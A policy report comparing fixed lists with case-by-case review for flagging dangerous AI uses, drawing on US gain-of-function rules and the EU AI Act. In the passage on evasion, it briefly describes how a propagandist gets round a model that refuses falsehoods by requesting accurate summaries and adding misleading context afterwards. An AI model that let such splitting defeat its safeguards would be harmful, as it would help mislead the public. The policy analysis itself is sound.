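# Fixed Lists and Case-by-Case Review for Flagging Dangerous AI Uses

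## What it means to flag an AI use, and the two ways of doing it

Nearly all uses of artificial intelligence (AI) are harmless, but a few could do grave damage, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a virus more contagious. There are too many uses for any company, regulator or committee to examine each one closely, so anyone who wants to catch the dangerous ones beforehand must first flag some uses, which means picking out a smaller number to examine.

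There are two basic ways to flag a use. One is to list in advance the categories that count as dangerous and flag whatever falls into them. The other is to have a person or a committee judge each case. Governments have used both for hazardous biology and for construction projects that might harm the environment, and companies and legislators now use both for AI.

### Flagging, judging and permitting

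Flagging a use means marking it for a closer look. Judging it means weighing how much harm it could do, and how likely that harm is, against its benefits. Permitting or banning it means deciding whether the person may go ahead. Different people often handle these steps. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for example, the scientist attests in writing whether a project might meet the definition of dangerous research, an independent body reviews the projects that might, and a funding agency makes the funding decision.

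Someone who reads a flag as a ban will want the flagging rule to be as narrow as possible, while someone who reads it as a request for a second look can accept a rule that covers a fair amount of harmless work. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed treating research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "dual-use research of concern". Biologists use that label for legitimate research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote that the label does not imply a prohibition, and pointed out that biologists still carry out gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities.

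In AI, flagging a use, judging it, and permitting or banning it can be closely linked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs automated filters called classifiers that may interrupt security work such as analysing malware. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, professionals whose work is repeatedly interrupted can apply for freer access by describing the work, confirming who they are and attesting to security controls. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, and it can later narrow or withdraw any access it grants. Here the classifier flags the use, reviewers judge it, and Anthropic permits it by granting access. But the classifier also stops the request when it flags it, so the flag is in effect a ban for a user who never applies.

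### What counts as a use

In this report, an AI use consists of a model, a purpose, a user and a setting. Changing any of these can change how dangerous the use is.

A request to find a way into a hospital's patient database is routine defence if it comes from a tester whom the hospital has hired, working on a copy of the system, but the start of an attack if it comes from an extortion gang facing the live system. The model and even the wording may be identical in both cases. Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026 and released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. The company reasoned that queries which help security professionals and biologists could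 be dangerous in the hands of malicious actors. It has kept this arrangement, and the newest version is open only to vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A flagger who sees only the request therefore lacks much of the information needed to decide. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, illustrates this with phishing, which means tricking people by email into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary text about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails in general, including marketing. The essay allows for exceptions, mainly sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. For such material, a category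 on a list is enough, because no fact about the user could change the answer.

The essay's title is a slight overstatement, since the model is one of the four parts. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passed it to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which makes sense only if part of the danger comes from what the model can do.

Older arguments about "dual-use" technology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, divide in the same way. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts definitions based on a technology's inherent characteristics with definitions based on its context or users. An inspector can apply the first kind by examining the object alone, but the second kind requires knowing who has the object and why, and that information usually comes from someone with a stake in the inspector's decision.

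### Lists, reviews and functional definitions

An enumerated list is a fixed, published set of categories, and any use that falls into one of them is flagged. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, attaches special duties to "high-risk" systems mainly by listing their uses. Whoever applies a list decides whether a use belongs to a category without assessing how dangerous that particular use is, because the people who wrote the list already judged the danger of the category as a whole.

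In case-by-case review, a person or committee judges one particular use, guided by general criteria. The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) describes a talk in which Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison placed this approach between two extremes. Regulators can assume that a technology is safe and hold no special review unless they see a specific sign of hazard, or they can treat everything as dangerous until someone proves it safe. Case-by-case review makes neither assumption and examines each use. It needs a trigger, which is the condition that sends a case to the reviewers, and a referral, which is the act of bringing the case to them. The person proposing the use usually makes the referral.

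A functional definition falls between a list and a review. It describes what it covers by expected effect, such as "likely to spread widely", instead of by name. The US biology policy of July 2026 relies on one. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes the change as replacing a limited list of pathogens with an approach centred on the potential consequences of research. Like a list, a functional definition is written down, public and the same for everyone, but applying it requires someone to forecast an effect, as a review does.

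One case shows how far the methods can diverge. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The company noted that the same skill, in the wrong hands, could help someone design dangerous viruses. Suppose a laboratory wants to use the model for this work:

- A list with an entry for "virus design" flags the laboratory at once.
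- A list of named dangerous pathogens lets it pass, since these viruses would not be on it.
- A functional definition covering work likely to make a virus more harmful flags it only if someone expects that result.
- A committee would want to know who runs the laboratory and what will happen to the predictions, and might decide either way.

The two lists differ from each other as much as either differs from the committee's decisions. Which uses get flagged therefore depends a good deal on what a list names, as well as on whether there is one.

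Most working systems combine fixed lists with case-by-case review. A list can name things (a virus), effects (easier transmission) or purposes (ranking patients for treatment), and the earlier US rules for biology combined 15 named agents and toxins with seven kinds of effect. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), on the environmental effects of public and private projects, uses both a list and a review. Projects in its first annex always undergo an assessment. For those in its second annex, each member state decides whether to require one through case-by-case examination, fixed thresholds or both. The authority must consider set criteria and publish its main reasons for requiring an assessment or not. These steps settle only whether a full assessment will follow, so they are flagging in the strict sense. According to the International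 Association for Impact Assessment's *Directive Implementation*, many member states have turned the scheme into a "traffic light", in which red projects always need an assessment, green projects never do, and amber projects may.

Microsoft's internal rules for AI are a similar blend. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes "restricted" uses, which a central office defines and updates from time to time, and "sensitive" uses, which staff must report to that office for further steps. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a case qualifies for sensitive-use review if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. These criteria are a short list of functional definitions, and a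 case that meets any of them goes to review.

### Four outcomes and four tests

Whatever the method, a flagging decision can turn out in four ways.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous use** | Correct flag | Miss |
| **Harmless use** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The table simplifies real cases. Flagging a use means predicting danger, so a risky project that ends well may still have deserved its flag. Wrong flags are also easier to notice than misses. A user whose harmless request is blocked by a filter knows at once and can complain. A miss comes to light only if harm follows and someone traces it back, so any count of misses is likely to be too low.

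The rest of this report compares the methods on four tests. The most important test is how many dangerous uses a method fails to flag. These misses include evasion, in which someone arranges or describes a use so that it falls outside the rule but remains dangerous. For example, AI Snake Oil describes how a propagandist can get around a model that refuses to write falsehoods by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards.

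A rule has the opposite fault, overbreadth, when it covers much that is harmless. Anthropic knowingly accepted overbreadth with Fable 5, diverting most requests about biology and chemistry so that it could release the model sooner. The company reported that its safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct flags and false alarms, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of sessions with false alarms. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist would have triggered the safeguards far more often than a novelist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions, and against restricting whole fields of science.

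A method is consistent if two people who apply it to the same use reach the same answer. Vague criteria make that hard. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe guidelines that told biologists to consider scenarios that were "credible", "realistic" or "plausible", and also ones that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They argue that scientists could hardly put such language into practice, and that this is one reason the guidelines had little lasting effect on science.

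The remaining test is reviewer capacity, the number of cases a method can handle before the queue grows too long or reviewers read too superficially. Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Over the same months, its staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for guidance, and the company used a small set of factual questions to route each product automatically to the relevant requirements. Too many cases can also lower the quality of human review, which "may become perfunctory", as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts it.

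Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. A broader rule misses fewer dangerous uses, but it flags more harmless work and sends more cases to the reviewers. More precise wording helps two readers agree, but it also shows people trying to evade the rule exactly where the boundary is.

### Why biology is the usual comparison

Much of the experience with flagging comes from the life sciences, which writers on AI often cite. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) looks to biosecurity for lessons on controlling technologies that could cause severe harm, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) holds that decades of US regulation of biological research have shown what works and what does not. Biological research and AI use are alike in three ways. First, most of the work is legitimate, and even alarming experiments can have a public-health purpose. The scientists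 who altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals justified the work as protection against pandemics. Second, misuse is rare but could be catastrophic. Third, the decision has to be made before the result is known. Policies on dual-use research ask scientists whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will yield a more infectious pathogen, and the U.S. Government now sets the threshold at an outcome that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". A company about to release a new AI model has to make a similar guess about what people will do with it.

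Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves note that the comparison has limits. Biology's rules work largely through government grants, whereas private money pays for most large AI models. A language model also has a far wider range of uses than a laboratory experiment, many of them unknown to its makers. Evidence from biology is therefore a better guide to how people apply a definition or fill in a form than to how a government could make an AI company comply.

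## Twenty years of lists and reviews in dangerous biology

Between 2012 and 2026 the US government issued five main sets of rules for flagging dangerous biological research. Each time, it could name the organisms that make an experiment dangerous, name the effects that do, or describe the danger in general terms and leave the rest to someone's judgment. Most of the changes followed alarm over a pair of papers on bird flu, a run of laboratory accidents, or a pandemic.

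### Seven experiments and a definition

The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) made an early proposal that combined a list with local review. An expert committee listed seven types of risky study, defined by their effects, which it called "experiments of concern". They included making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines ineffective. Scientists who wanted to do such work would first need approval from their Institutional Biosafety Committee, a panel of the kind that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions. The expert committee also warned that regulating only American researchers would have little effect, because biological knowledge and tools had already spread widely.

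Three years later the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on legitimate science that others could misuse, wrote a general definition instead. It defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as research that can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or materiel (reproduced in Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The board added that this forecast should rest on "current understanding", so nobody has to foresee discoveries that might make the work dangerous later. Without the word "directly", the definition would cover much of microbiology, because almost any result in the field could help a weapon-maker after enough further work.

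Applying this definition requires someone to think about who might misuse the result and how, whereas the seven experiments can be applied by checking a project against a list. The board recommended a review process to go with the definition, but the government took five years to adopt one.

### The bird flu experiments and the two-part test

In late 2011 the board received two draft papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The papers described how scientists had mutated the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model human flu. The board had no legal power over publication, but it first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself,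 voting unanimously for full publication of an updated version of one paper and by 12 to 6 for a revised version of the other. Meanwhile 39 flu researchers, including the papers' main authors, had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year.

By the time anyone outside the laboratories weighed the danger, the virus existed. All that remained to decide was how much to print. The government's first general policy, which it issued shortly after the March vote, moved the decision forward to the moment when a scientist asks for money. It worked in steps:

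1. Does the project use any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins?
2. Can one reasonably anticipate that it will produce any of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible?
3. If the answer to both is yes, does the project also meet the 2007 definition of DURC?

Only a project that passed all three had its risks and benefits weighed. The funding agency then reviewed a plan to reduce the risks and could refuse the money if the plan was inadequate.

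If the ferret teams had applied under this policy, the two-part test would have flagged their work without any argument about its merits, because highly pathogenic H5N1 is one of the 15 agents and greater transmissibility through the air is one of the seven effects. The third step calls for judgment, but the answer would probably have been yes there too, since the board's first reaction was that some details could help people "with malevolent intent". Epstein also concludes that the policy would have captured the work. This is weak evidence for the list, though, because the officials who issued it already knew about the ferret experiments, and it may do much worse on dangerous work they hadn't seen.

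The list of agents limits the number of cases, because a laboratory that works with none of the 15 doesn't have to check the list of effects. The list of effects excludes the many projects that use a dangerous agent for ordinary purposes, such as testing a drug against it. Because a project must involve both a listed agent and a listed effect, the test would not have flagged an experiment that made an unlisted virus more transmissible.

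Epstein complains that the policy covered many agents and effects besides transmissible flu, the problem that had prompted the debate, but held an experiment that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than one that risked a much smaller harm. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded with a separate framework for H5N1 alone. Experiments likely to make the virus spread between mammals through respiratory droplets had to go to reviewers above the agency that wanted to fund them, and the reviewers had to confirm that each project met all seven criteria. The most important criterion, in Epstein's view, was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Under this principle, which he calls "No Blue Sky", nobody should build a pathogen that is very unlikely to evolve naturally, because the laboratory would then be the only likely source of an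 outbreak.

The framework named only one virus and was soon out of date. By April 2013, Chinese health authorities had reported deaths from a different bird flu, H7N9. HHS added it that August, about six months after the original framework. That is fairly quick for a government rule, but HHS amended the framework only because people had already died and the new strain was in the news.

A further policy in September 2014 kept the 15 agents and seven effects and gave the job of applying them to the lead scientist, a designated contact at each institution and an institutional review entity (IRE), the committee that assesses such research locally. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large government funder of medical research, applied the policy to awards on applications submitted from January 2015. Institutions had until that September to put it into practice, and from then on much of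 the flagging depended on people inside the institution that wanted the grant.

### Judging the pathogen that an experiment would produce

The next change began with accidents. In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, two of the country's leading biological institutions, reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria when they meant to send inactivated samples, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. These lapses showed how easily a virus made more dangerous in a lab might escape, though none of them involved that kind of work. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

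Scientists disagreed about what should follow. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to halt the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a group that included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that such research often has unanticipated results, which makes risk-benefit analyses hard to get right. If they are right, case-by-case review in general has the same problem, since reviewers must assess an experiment before anyone knows its results.

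The advisory board proposed a way forward in 2016, and the White House largely adopted it in guidance of January 2017. HHS put the guidance into effect that December. The new rules dropped named viruses altogether. They covered a "potential pandemic pathogen", which had to meet two conditions:

- it is likely to be highly transmissible and to spread widely and uncontrollably in human populations;
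- it is likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death in humans.

An experiment needed review if it was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one resulting from an increase in a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The starting organism did not matter, so even work that began with an animal virus that had never infected a person needed review if the altered version was likely to meet both conditions. The rule did not cover a natural virus collected from the wild, however deadly, because nobody had enhanced it.

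This was a functional definition, and Epstein considers it a significant advance, the first time US policy had defined such research "in a risk-based, rather than a list-based, way". It deals with the H7N9 problem directly, because the rule can cover a new strain before any official has heard of it. But it requires someone to predict the properties of a pathogen that does not exist yet. Some researchers objected that this is impossible by definition, because if they knew the result they would have no reason to do the experiment. Epstein answers that any policy meant to prevent harm must work from forecasts, and that the only alternative to reasonable anticipation is unreasonable anticipation. This rebuts the demand for certainty, but it is less help to a scientist who has to mark yes or no on a form when an equally reasonable colleague would have marked the opposite.

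The 2017 guidance also contained an exemption that the advisory board had not recommended. The board had said that disease surveillance and vaccine production would generally not need extra review, but insisted that any study creating a pathogen with both dangerous properties should get it. The White House instead decided that pathogens modified during surveillance, or while developing and producing vaccines, did not count as enhanced potential pandemic pathogens at all. The definition now depended on an experiment's purpose as well as what it would produce, so a laboratory could in principle make the same virus under two project titles and need review for only one of them.

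After COVID-19, it became clear how much room the wording left for argument. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which scientists attached spike proteins from several bat coronaviruses to another bat virus and tested the results in mice engineered to carry a human receptor. NIH has said that this project could not have produced the COVID-19 virus, because the viruses were genetically too different. It had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the grant, but it required the scientists to stop and report back if any of the combined viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, insisted that it had not. Epstein attributes this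 quarrel to two meanings of the phrase. Paul meant any research that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that requires review under the 2017 framework.

HHS reviewed only four proposals under that framework in about seven years. The 15-agent policy stayed in force throughout, so the country used both a list and a functional definition, with different reviewers for each.

### The 2024 policy, overtaken on its first day

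In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy merged the existing rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 kept the agent list and made it much longer. According to a January 2025 NIH notice, it covered every pathogen and toxin on the federal select agent list, all the organisms in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the next-highest group. To fall in Category 1, a project still had to meet two other conditions: it had to be likely to produce a listed effect, and reviewers had to find that it was dual use research of concern (DURC).

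Category 2 kept the functional definition but revised it. COVID-19 had shown that a virus can devastate the world while killing only a small share of the people it infects, so the new wording replaced "highly virulent" with a likelihood of "moderate to severe" disease. The revision also removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines, on the advisory board's advice. Applying the definition still required a forecast, but "reasonably anticipated" was now defined for the first time, to mean that experts in the relevant field would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. This excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

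However, the 2024 version dropped the No Blue Sky principle from its criteria for funding, although every version since 2013 had included it in some form. Epstein finds the omission difficult to explain. Benefits must still justify the risks, but he worries that scientists could now argue that fundamental knowledge might one day be valuable enough to justify almost any danger. Reviewers would then have very few grounds for refusing anything.

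The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. According to the University of Florida's *July 2026 United States Government (USG) Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences*, the order told agencies to prepare to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", including research subject to either category, until the government revised or replaced the policy. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research on 7 May, and on 18 June it required every grant recipient to search its portfolio for affected projects. The June notice also ended support for dangerous projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight.

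The 2024 policy formally took effect while much of the research it was meant to send to review was being suspended. There seems to be no published account of any project completing a review under it, so its long list of agents and its repaired definition remain nearly untested. The order had called for a replacement within 120 days, by early September 2025, but the replacement is dated 20 July 2026.

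### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government policy sorts research with biological agents into tiers. Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research" at all. They may fund *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, but only after an outside review. The definition has two halves, and research must meet both. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

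1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse;
2. disrupting immunity, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, against the agent;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
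7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to something society depends on, such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This half of the definition largely determines which research is covered. Microbiologists routinely change what a virus can infect, often to make it easier to study in a dish, and the fifth outcome alone would cover much of this work.

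The ferret experiments were meant to increase the transmissibility of a virus that kills many of the people it infects, and they did. That fits the fourth outcome in the definition, and an escape could well have caused the societal harm that the second half requires. A project like this would have gone to a risk-benefit assessment in 2012 and might have been funded, but in 2026 it would most likely fall under the funding ban. Under a footnote to the definition, however, the benefit of developing medical countermeasures should be weighed against the potential harm. A scientist could use this footnote to argue that a project's benefits keep it out of the prohibited class.

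The line between banned and reviewable research is hard to locate. The policy bans projects that carry a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and sends research that "could potentially" produce one to review. It defines having "the potential" with the same sentence about non-trivial likelihood that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define "substantial risk".

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project meets either definition and confirm the decision in writing. A signed statement that it meets neither is called a negative attestation. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate. If the project may meet a definition, the scientist and the IRE prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is seriously considering the proposal, they then prepare a full assessment and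 a plan for reducing the risk, including any changes to the experiments. The IRE must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.

The agency passes these papers to a single review body for the whole government. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although federal funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. The review body's main task is to make sure that the research is not in the prohibited class. It should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 in urgent cases, and the agency then decides on funding. Under the 2013 and 2017 rules, a separate department-level review did the equivalent work, and only HHS ever set one up under the 2017 guidance.

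After a grant is awarded, the IRE must re-examine each approved project at least once a year. A scientist whose results start to look like dangerous gain-of-function research must stop work immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

Agencies must look for projects that scientists have wrongly cleared, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but it doesn't have to audit any. A scientist or institution can lose federal research funding, and eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years, if a negative attestation is deliberately false. The same penalties can apply for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. Agencies must also make recipients confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which is the language of the False Claims Act, the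 main law against defrauding the government. A scientist who refers a harmless project faces extra paperwork and a delay, but none of these penalties.

### What became of the list

The people who wrote the policy describe it as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". That is accurate for how the rule treats organisms, but not for how it treats effects. A broad legal definition of a biological agent has replaced the 15 agents and the longer list that followed them. It covers any microorganism, infectious material or toxin able to harm living things, food, equipment or natural resources.

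| Rules | Organisms covered | Effects that trigger review |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven listed effects |
| 2017 | Any pathogen, judged by what it would become | Wide spread and severe disease in humans |
| 2024, Category 1 | A much longer list of agents | Listed effects |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen that has, or would gain, pandemic potential | Greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, or work with certain extinct or previously enhanced pathogens |
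| 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | Seven listed outcomes, if they could cause serious societal harm |

The 2026 outcomes are a fixed, published list, and research that can produce none of them is outside the definition, however worrying it looks. The list has seven outcomes, just as the 2012 policy had seven effects, and the wording overlaps heavily. Both include "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent and increasing its stability or transmissibility. The list of effects goes back to the experiments of concern of 2004 and has outlasted the list of organisms that officials added to it in 2012.

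Part of this shift dates to 2017, when officials defined pandemic research by its results. In 2026 they applied a results-based rule to the whole field, including agents that threaten only crops or livestock, and stopped using named agents to screen cases out first. A laboratory working on an obscure plant virus could once stop its review because the virus was not a named agent. Now it has to ask whether its experiment might produce one of seven outcomes and whether the consequences could be serious.

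Named lists also keep a minor role in the policy. The first outcome mentions mirror organisms by name, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. The government must publish, as appropriate, a list of foreign "entities of concern", update it at least once a year, and refuse to fund life-science research that involves them abroad. This list covers users and places rather than microbes. The separate federal rules on select agents, which have their own list of pathogens and toxins, remain unchanged. Similarly, in its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposes new biosafety rules covering all biohazards and plans to move the classification of organisms by risk group from an appendix of the current guidelines into supporting materials, where laboratory staff will presumably still consult it.

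### The wait for guidance

A policy that relies on judgment needs guidance for the people who judge, but the July text gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing it. An early passage allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027, and a later one allows 120 days, until 17 November 2026. In a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised guidance within 120 days and said that projects already identified as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until its own requirements were ready. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed those projects as paused and had no instructions beyond the July notice. No agency appears to have published full implementation guidance by the first week of December.

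Slow starts are normal for these rules. Institutions had about a year to prepare for the 2014 policy, and again for the 2024 one, but this time research stopped in the meantime. The suspension that began in May 2025 lifts only when agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists, so some laboratories have now waited about a year and a half for a review that nobody has been able to give them. It is also too early to know how well the 2026 definition works, because there are no figures yet on how many scientists sign negative attestations or how often an audit overturns one.

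### How pathogens differ from AI uses

The biological rules centre on physical objects. Even the functional definitions of 2017 and 2026 concern an organism that a laboratory must obtain, store and grow. An inspector can look in the freezer, and NIH could limit how fast the Wuhan viruses grew because scientists can measure growth. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. For AI, the nearest thing to a nameable agent is the model, but naming the model does little to separate dangerous uses from legitimate ones, because a hospital's security tester and an extortion gang can send it the same request. A list of AI uses therefore has to name purposes or effects from the start.

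Biology's experience is also poor preparation for the number of cases in AI. HHS reviewed four proposals in about seven years, while Microsoft alone handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases in a single year. The HHS count leaves out everything that local committees examined, so the true gap is smaller. But a process that allows 90 days and a full written assessment for each referral depends on referrals being rare. Even the screening step before it, a signed statement for each project, would be hard to copy for a chatbot whose users start new tasks every few minutes.

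It is also unclear who could sign for a general-purpose AI model. A biological project has a lead scientist, a written plan and a fairly definite end, and if the work starts to become dangerous, a named person has a duty to stop it. A general-purpose model has no comparable plan, and customers can connect it to new tools or retrain it after release. A company could honestly attest that it intends no harm, but a reviewer would learn very little from that about what will happen. The closest biological rule is the IRE's annual re-examination, which works because the committee knows which laboratory to visit.

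Finally, a grant application gives the government a document to review, a deadline for reviewing it and money to withhold. Epstein points out that the executive branch cannot act on privately funded research without authority from Congress, and according to the first footnote of the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would need new legislation. The screening of DNA orders has the same gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* describes a workable federal system that covers federally funded science, and calls on Congress to extend it to everyone else.

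The July policy extends the government's leverage as a funder about as far as it can go. Institutions that take any federal life-science money must look for dangerous projects that other funders pay for and report them every year. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures and warned that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracting. A private AI developer has no research grant to lose. One that sells to the government might take the warning about contracts seriously, but the warning would not give officials an application to examine before the model reaches its users.

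## Writing a list of dangerous AI uses

Anyone who writes a list of dangerous AI uses must first decide what its entries will name. They can name a sector, a purpose, a harmful outcome, something a model can do, a kind of user, or the amount of computing power used to make a model. The European Union's AI Act has entries of all six kinds. Legislators amended it in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current text.

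### What the entries can name

A list of sectors, such as education or law enforcement, is the easiest to apply. Most people can tell whether a product is meant for schools, and many sectors already have a regulator. But an entry for education covers timetabling software as well as software that decides who gets a place. The AI Act therefore uses sectors only as headings. Its Annex III names eight areas, and only certain uses within each count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), most AI systems in those areas are therefore not classified as high-risk. A list of sectors also has no obvious place for a danger that isn't specific to one sector, such as a convincing phishing email.

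Most entries in Annex III name a purpose, such as filtering job applications. The company that sells a system must state its purpose in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, so an inspector can check the purpose before anyone uses the system. The weakness is that buyers may use the system for something else. The Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and defines it as use outside the intended purpose. A use that the seller has clearly and consistently ruled out therefore doesn't put the system on the list, even if some buyers will predictably try it.

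An entry can also name the harm. The Act bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This covers techniques not yet invented and leaves out harmless persuasion. But because the definition is functional, someone has to predict the technique's effect. They must also judge whether it impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, and whether that person would otherwise have decided differently.

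Capability entries describe what a model can do, whoever uses it. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". A developer can test for capabilities before release, and one flag on a model draws attention to every product built on it. But the flag is the same whether the user is the hospital's security tester or the extortion gang. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a model could drop below the line because its rivals improved, while remaining as dangerous as before.

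Several entries in Annex III apply only when the user is a public authority, such as the police, or someone acting for it. One reason to name the user is that a police force has the power to arrest someone its software wrongly flags. Another is that a user's identity is fairly easy to check. But the same software falls outside the entry when someone else uses it. The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. Because the firm is acting on its own behalf, its system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading, even though a mistake could throw suspicion on an innocent client.

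Computing power is the most mechanical choice. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps). Two engineers with the same records should get about the same total. A developer can also estimate the total in advance, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

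But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. It doesn't measure what the model learned in training, and the total leaves out the computation that users spend on hard problems after release. Better algorithms can also produce the same ability with less training, so the Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

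If an AI use consists of a model, a purpose, a user and a setting, an entry that names only one of these leaves the others open. The writers of a list can narrow an entry by naming several. For example, one entry in Annex III covers systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution, which specifies the user, the purpose and the setting. Each added condition removes some false alarms but also gives people another way to avoid the entry.

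### Translating biology's categories

Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote their list by translation. They took the seven effects that US biosecurity advisers had used to identify research of concern and wrote a counterpart for language models beside each one. In shortened form, their table reads:

| Effect in biology | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | People can use models for persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
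| Disrupts immunity or vaccines | Models outpace countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking, and can insert errors that are hard to detect |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, with no robust means of control |
| Spreads more easily | Models can disguise malicious code or intent, and generate text faster than people can control |
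| Infects new hosts | Low cost widens the range of people who can misuse models |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Society relies more on AI-generated content and trusts its information sources less |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

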